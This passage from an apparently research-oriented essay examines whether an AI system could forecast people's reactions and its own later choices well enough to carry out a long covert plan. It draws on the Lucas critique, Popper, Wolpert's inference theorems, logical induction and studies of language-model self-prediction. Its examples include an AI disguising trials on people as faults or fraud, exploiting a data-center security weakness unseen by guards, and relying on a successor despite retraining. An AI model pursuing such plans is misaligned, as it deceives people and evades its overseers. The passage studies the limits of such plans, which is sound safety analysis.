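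A second reply is that an AI system could run small trials, but a trial too small to change people's beliefs measures only how they behave while their beliefs are unchanged. A government that tried 10% inflation for one year would find output 4% above trend and conclude that the old model was right. If the trial ran long enough to show what happens after people catch on, they would learn what the government was doing, and they could learn an AI system's intentions from its trial in the same way.

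The system could get around this by trying things on groups that don't communicate, or by making a trial look like an ordinary fault or fraud. A disguised trial would show how people respond to faults and fraud, which would be useful if the real attempt could also pass for one. The system could also experiment on simulated people, so that real people would learn nothing from the trials. But the results would only be as good as the simulation, and the system most needs to know whether the simulation stays accurate in new conditions.

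The third reply is that the system could adjust as events unfold, as a chess engine does after each move. Suppose people in the inflation example close half the gap between expected and actual inflation each year. The gains in output are then 4%, 2%, 1% and so on, which add up to 8% of a year's output. A forecaster who expected each year's gain to match the last would always predict twice the actual gain. One who noticed the halving could predict the remaining gains exactly, provided people kept learning at the same rate.

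Half of the total gain comes in the first year, before people have adjusted at all. Lucas thought that people would adapt slowly in most cases, which favors an AI system that can finish its task quickly. But he also pointed out that some policies change behavior immediately. Households that hear about a temporary tax, for instance, adjust their spending plans at once. A system that relied on slow adaptation would have to know beforehand that its own actions would not cause such an immediate change.

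### What evidence would settle it

None of the tests of simulated subjects is similar enough to the disputed case to settle it. A better test would have forecasters register their predictions before people faced a situation unlike any in the training data. These people would know that an opponent was trying to predict them, and they would have time to talk to one another and change their approach. Researchers would score the forecasts of people's first response separately from forecasts of later ones.

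Laboratory games could provide this cheaply. Researchers could train a model on thousands of rounds of a game, then change the rules or introduce a hostile player and compare the model's forecasts with those from a rule of thumb. If the model's advantage lasted as the changes grew larger and the players learned, that would support the view that the model had learned something stable about people. If the advantage shrank toward zero, Lucas's argument would apply to language models too. The experiments would need enough players to detect a moderate loss of accuracy, since weak tests are one reason economists still disagree about the critique.

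Real policies are another source of evidence, with higher stakes and less control. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) asks language models whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly if a government had not adopted a particular policy. Random guessing among these three answers would be right a third of the time, and even a correct answer is too coarse for a plan that depends on how many people will resist and how soon. The policies are also in the past, so a model's training data may describe their effects. Forecasts made before an unfamiliar policy takes effect would be more informative, especially if they included the size and timing of people's response.

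## Whether a predictor can foresee its own knowledge and decisions

An AI system that could forecast people's responses would still have to forecast itself. If its plan takes months, the outcome depends on what the system learns along the way and what it then decides to do. People will respond to those decisions, so if the system predicts its decisions wrongly, it will also predict people's responses wrongly. Several philosophers and mathematicians have argued that no predictor, however powerful, can fully foresee its own knowledge or choices.

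### Popper's argument about future knowledge

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper gave a short refutation of "historicism", his name for the belief that a science of history could foretell its course. The argument has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
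3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicists are therefore attempting something impossible.

Mises Wire calls the second step the key one. Popper defended it by arguing that people cannot know today what they will first discover tomorrow, because then they would have discovered it today. For example, a mathematician who can already write out tomorrow's proof has the proof today. Popper also claimed to have proved that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

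Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but not its date, its likelihood or those effects that would be much the same whatever was discovered. Suppose a drug company knows that about one compound in 200 kills a certain bacterium, and it plans to test 1,000 new compounds, 20 a week. It can't know which of them will work until it tests them. But it can be 99.3% sure that at least one will, it can expect the first success after about ten weeks, and it can predict that doctors will prescribe the resulting drug. The third step of the argument is too sweeping, because many historical events don't depend on the details of any new discovery.

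The argument also applies only to a predictor's own discoveries. A teacher can foresee what her pupils will learn next week because she already knows it. An AI system far ahead of human scientists could foresee much of what they would discover next. But it could not foresee the content of its own discoveries. This would matter if its plan included a step such as "find a weakness in the data center's security". The system might be confident of finding one, but it might not be able to predict whether using it would alert the guards, because that could depend on which weakness it found.

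### Predictions that their subject reads

A separate argument, the diagonal argument, concerns what a predictor will do. If a machine reads a card predicting that a lamp will be "on" or "off" and then sets the lamp to the opposite, no card can be right. With 1 for on and 0 for off, a card marked b produces the state 1 − b, which never equals b. The name comes from Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every real number. He constructed a number that differs from the first on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on.

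The lamp machine has no free will and makes no random choices, so its defiance is evidence of neither. Anyone who knows how it works can predict what it will do with any card, as long as they don't put that prediction on the card. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that full information about a free agent will not always be enough to predict its choice, even if it doesn't choose at random. The qualifier "always" is needed because the diagonal argument applies only to an agent that learns the prediction and is disposed to defy it, like Scriven's avoider.

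An agent that predicts its own action necessarily knows the prediction, so every self-prediction is a public forecast, and secrecy can't keep it from affecting the action. But most agents don't want to prove themselves wrong. Someone who predicts that she will eat breakfast tomorrow will probably eat it, so her forecast is a fixed point.

In 1960, the British physicist Donald MacKay made a related claim about predictions told to the person they are about. Suppose that the brain is as mechanical as a clock, and that a scientist calculates a woman's next brain state in full. If she believed the prediction, her brain would change and the calculation would no longer describe it. The scientist could allow for this and find a prediction that would be correct if she believed it, but only then, so she would not be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concluded that there is no complete prediction of her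 brain state that she would have to accept as correct whatever she believed, even if onlookers who told her nothing could predict her perfectly.

MacKay's claim holds only if the prediction is complete. If the woman would choose tea whether or not she believed a forecast, she would be wrong to reject the forecast "you will choose tea". His claim also doesn't rule out forecasts that allow for their own effect. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) cites adaptive control theory, a branch of engineering, against earlier writers who thought such forecasts were impossible.

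### Two devices that predict each other

Wolpert turned the diagonal argument into theorems about any physical system that predicts, observes or remembers, which he called an inference device. For a complete history of the universe u, a device has a setup X(u), such as the program and data in a computer, and a conclusion Y(u), which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device infers a fact about the world if, for each value the fact could have, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the fact has that value.

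No device can infer its own conclusion. It would have to correctly answer the question "Will your answer be no?", and both possible answers are wrong. In symbols, Y would have to equal −Y. This holds however much computing power the device has, even if somebody loads the correct answer into it beforehand, and even in a universe without chaos or quantum randomness. In this limited sense, Wolpert says, Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong to think that enough knowledge of the present would make the whole future predictable. But for any single fact that could turn out in more than one way, some possible device can infer it.

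Now take two devices with conclusions Y₁ and Y₂, and suppose that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Wolpert calls such devices distinguishable. If each could infer the other's conclusion, then:

- the first device would have a setup for the question "Will the second say yes?", which guarantees that Y₁ = Y₂
- the second device would have a setup for the question "Will the first say no?", which guarantees that Y₂ = −Y₁

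Some possible history contains both setups, and in that history the two conclusions would have to be equal and also opposite, which is the same contradiction as in matching pennies. So at most one of the devices can infer the other.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee that each device can infer the other. One device may still infer the other, and both may be right much of the time. In the simplest case with probabilities, each device has two equally likely setups that are statistically independent of the other's. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance, and proves that the product of the two accuracies is at most ¼. For example, each device could always be right about one question and guess at the other, which makes it right 75% of the time. If one device were always right, the other could do no better than chance.

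Two devices whose setups depend on each other may be able to infer each other, because the combinations of setups that would make their inferences contradict may never occur. Wolpert also defines strong inference, in which one device can bring about any setup of another and correctly report the other's conclusion, much as one computer emulates another. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not their setups depend on each other.

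Like Foster and Young's theorem about learning, these results allow for a contest between a good predictor and a poor one, so they offer little reassurance to the weaker side.

### Whether people can predict a choice while making it

Some philosophers think that an agent can't sensibly assign a probability to an option while deciding whether to take it. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) defends this view with an argument about bets. Suppose a woman who prefers tea to coffee is about to choose between them, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she chooses tea. Because the choice is hers, she would pay $9.99 for the ticket and then choose tea. If the most she would pay shows how probable she thinks it is that she will choose tea, she must be certain that she will. But then coffee is not a real possibility for her, and she has nothing to decide.

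Levi concludes that someone choosing between tea and coffee should not assign a probability to either choice. Otherwise the only options available to her would be those that are rational according to a theory of choice, so the theory could never rule any out. Wolfgang Spohn had already argued that such probabilities are useless, because to choose well she needs to know what would follow from each choice, but not how likely she is to make it.

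Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, objects to the argument about bets. A person can be willing to buy the ticket and choose tea without being willing to buy the ticket on its own. If she has any doubt that she will choose tea, she may refuse to pay nearly $10 for the ticket. Levi replies that she can't have such a doubt if the choice is under her control, and that if it isn't, she isn't deliberating.

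Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) answers many of the main arguments for Levi's view and suggests several uses for assigning probabilities to one's own options. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of Levi's view. Liu and Price (2018), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, consider the dispute largely a matter of terminology, or of which model of an agent one has in mind.

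The disagreement matters less than it seems for a long plan, because Levi accepts that people can assign probabilities to their own actions when they aren't deliberating about them. Suppose a researcher must decide on Monday whether to promise a report by Friday. Keeping the promise is worth 10 to her, breaking it is worth −20, and not promising is worth 0. If p is the probability that she will finish on time, the expected value of promising is 10p − 20(1 − p), so she should promise only if p is above two thirds. She can't settle on Monday how hard she will work on Thursday, so she has to predict it.

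### Trusting a later self

A planner that can't predict its later decisions may still have good reason to trust them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and sets these prices so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the algorithm's forecasts of its own later beliefs kept erring in a recognizable way, a strategy could profit from the errors without limit, so such errors must eventually disappear.

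In the long run, the algorithm doesn't forecast that its probabilities will rise or fall on average. Suppose it now gives a statement a probability of 30%, and forecasts that tomorrow's calculations will change this to either 90% or 10%. It must then give 90% a one-quarter chance, because 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%. It can forecast how likely it is to reach a high probability, but it can't forecast this with certainty unless its probability is already high. This is Popper's point in terms of probability. The algorithm also treats its later probabilities as reliable, so if it received information that it would one day give a statement more than 95%, it would give that statement at least 95% now.

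The algorithm can even handle a version of the diagonal argument. Consider the sentence "On a certain later day, the algorithm will give this sentence a probability below one half." The sentence is true if the algorithm does so and false otherwise. The algorithm's probability for such sentences settles extremely close to one half, and it can't predict in advance on which side the probability will fall. Perdomo's randomizing forecaster stays calibrated in much the same way.

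These guarantees mean that errors eventually disappear, but they set no useful limit on how long that takes. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that the algorithm's early beliefs can be almost anything, so a planner that has to act next month can't rely on them. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, consider an AI system that designs a smarter successor. The system can't predict its successor's decisions in detail, so it has to rely on what it knows about how the successor reasons. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers didn't know what moves it would play against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched for moves, so they had good reason to expect it to play to win.

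This kind of trust is hard to make precise for an agent that acts only on proofs. For such an agent, trusting a successor would mean proving that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" can also prove P. If it could prove that conditional for every statement P, it could prove every statement, including false ones. So an agent can't prove that reasoning as powerful as its own is reliable, unless its own reasoning is inconsistent.

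Agents that reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle. Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that some of them would see no advantage in modifying their later selves, even if they knew only the rule those selves would use to decide. The proofs make the strong assumptions that each modification can change only one response and that the agent knows how good its best later action will be. The researchers compare the second assumption to a chess player knowing the value of her next move before she has found it. So an agent could in principle trust its later self without predicting its decisions in detail, but nobody has shown that a realistic AI system would.

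### How well language models predict themselves

Researchers have also tested whether language models know their own behavior better than outsiders do. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict details of their own answers to prompts, such as the second character. The models predicted these details better than other models trained on the same facts did. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, question whether this shows introspection, since differences between the models could also explain it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that found no advantage beyond what would be expected because a model is most similar to itself.

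In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a broader test with nine behavioral evaluations and twelve versions of nine models. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model gave up correct answers in many academic subjects when a user objected, then asked the model to predict its rate for each subject. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with behavior, averaged over models and evaluations.

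| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

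The models could predict to some extent how AI assistants behave in general, but they could barely predict how they themselves differed from other assistants. The three frontier models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were better at predicting general behavior but no better at identifying their own tendencies. The models' predictions also favored themselves. When a high rate meant harmful behavior, they predicted a rate about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

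Blandfort and Pawar then trained models on records of the models' own behavior. This sometimes improved their predictions of that behavior, but it also changed the behavior, so a trained model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training. A system that studied itself this way would also have to predict how the studying would change it.

Other results are more favorable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted what each model would decide in a very similar case, with and without its explanation. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of prediction errors. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had made the same decision, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that models have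 some inside knowledge of how they decide.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one imaginary accident, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it was avoiding active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Mayne and colleagues asked about a decision the model had just made and tested it on a nearly identical case, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about habits across many situations. A long plan depends more on habits, and on choices the model hasn't made yet. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) found that models playing a game about trust predicted their own moves less accurately as the forecasts went from one round ahead to six.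 Barkan, Black and Sourbut found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) that every model they tested was overconfident about succeeding at tasks, and that several frontier models became more overconfident as they worked through long ones.

A well-informed observer currently seems able to forecast a model's general habits about as well as the model can, which is useful to the people who oversee it. Better training may change this. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that models learned to predict much better whether removing a hint from a prompt would change their answer.

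### Making the decision in advance

A planner can avoid predicting a later decision by making it now. An AI system could write a simple program that acts on a fixed date whatever happens. The system would then only need to predict what the program will do, which is much easier than predicting what it would decide after months of learning.

However, the program can't use anything the system learns later. Suppose a fixed plan would suit the circumstances 60% of the time, while a later self with new information would choose correctly 90% of the time if its aims hadn't changed. If d is the probability that its aims will have changed, leaving the decision open succeeds with probability 0.9(1 − d). The fixed plan is better only if d is more than one third.

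Deciding in advance can also keep an agent from making a worse choice just because it expects to make it. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a red or a green button twice, and researchers erase its memory of the first press before the second. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If the agent decides each press separately, it does better to press red whenever it thinks the other press has less than a one-in-three chance of being green. Expecting to press either color is therefore self-fulfilling. If the agent chooses a single rule for both presses, it picks green without having to predict itself.

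But Demski and colleagues think it unrealistic for a powerful agent to work out its response to every possible situation in one huge calculation beforehand. It would have to leave some decisions until later. A procedure fixed in advance can still help with these. In matching pennies, for example, a player can decide today to toss a coin tomorrow, so that she knows how she will choose but not which side of the penny she will show.

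A more open-ended procedure, such as "pursue this goal by whatever means look best at the time", would let the system use everything it learned. The system would then need to predict only that it would keep the goal and remain competent, as Deep Blue's programmers did for their machine. But Deep Blue's goal was part of its program, while developers retrain and replace language models. Even training a model to predict itself can change how it behaves. A system that expected to be retrained before it completed its plan would have much less reason to trust its later version to finish it.
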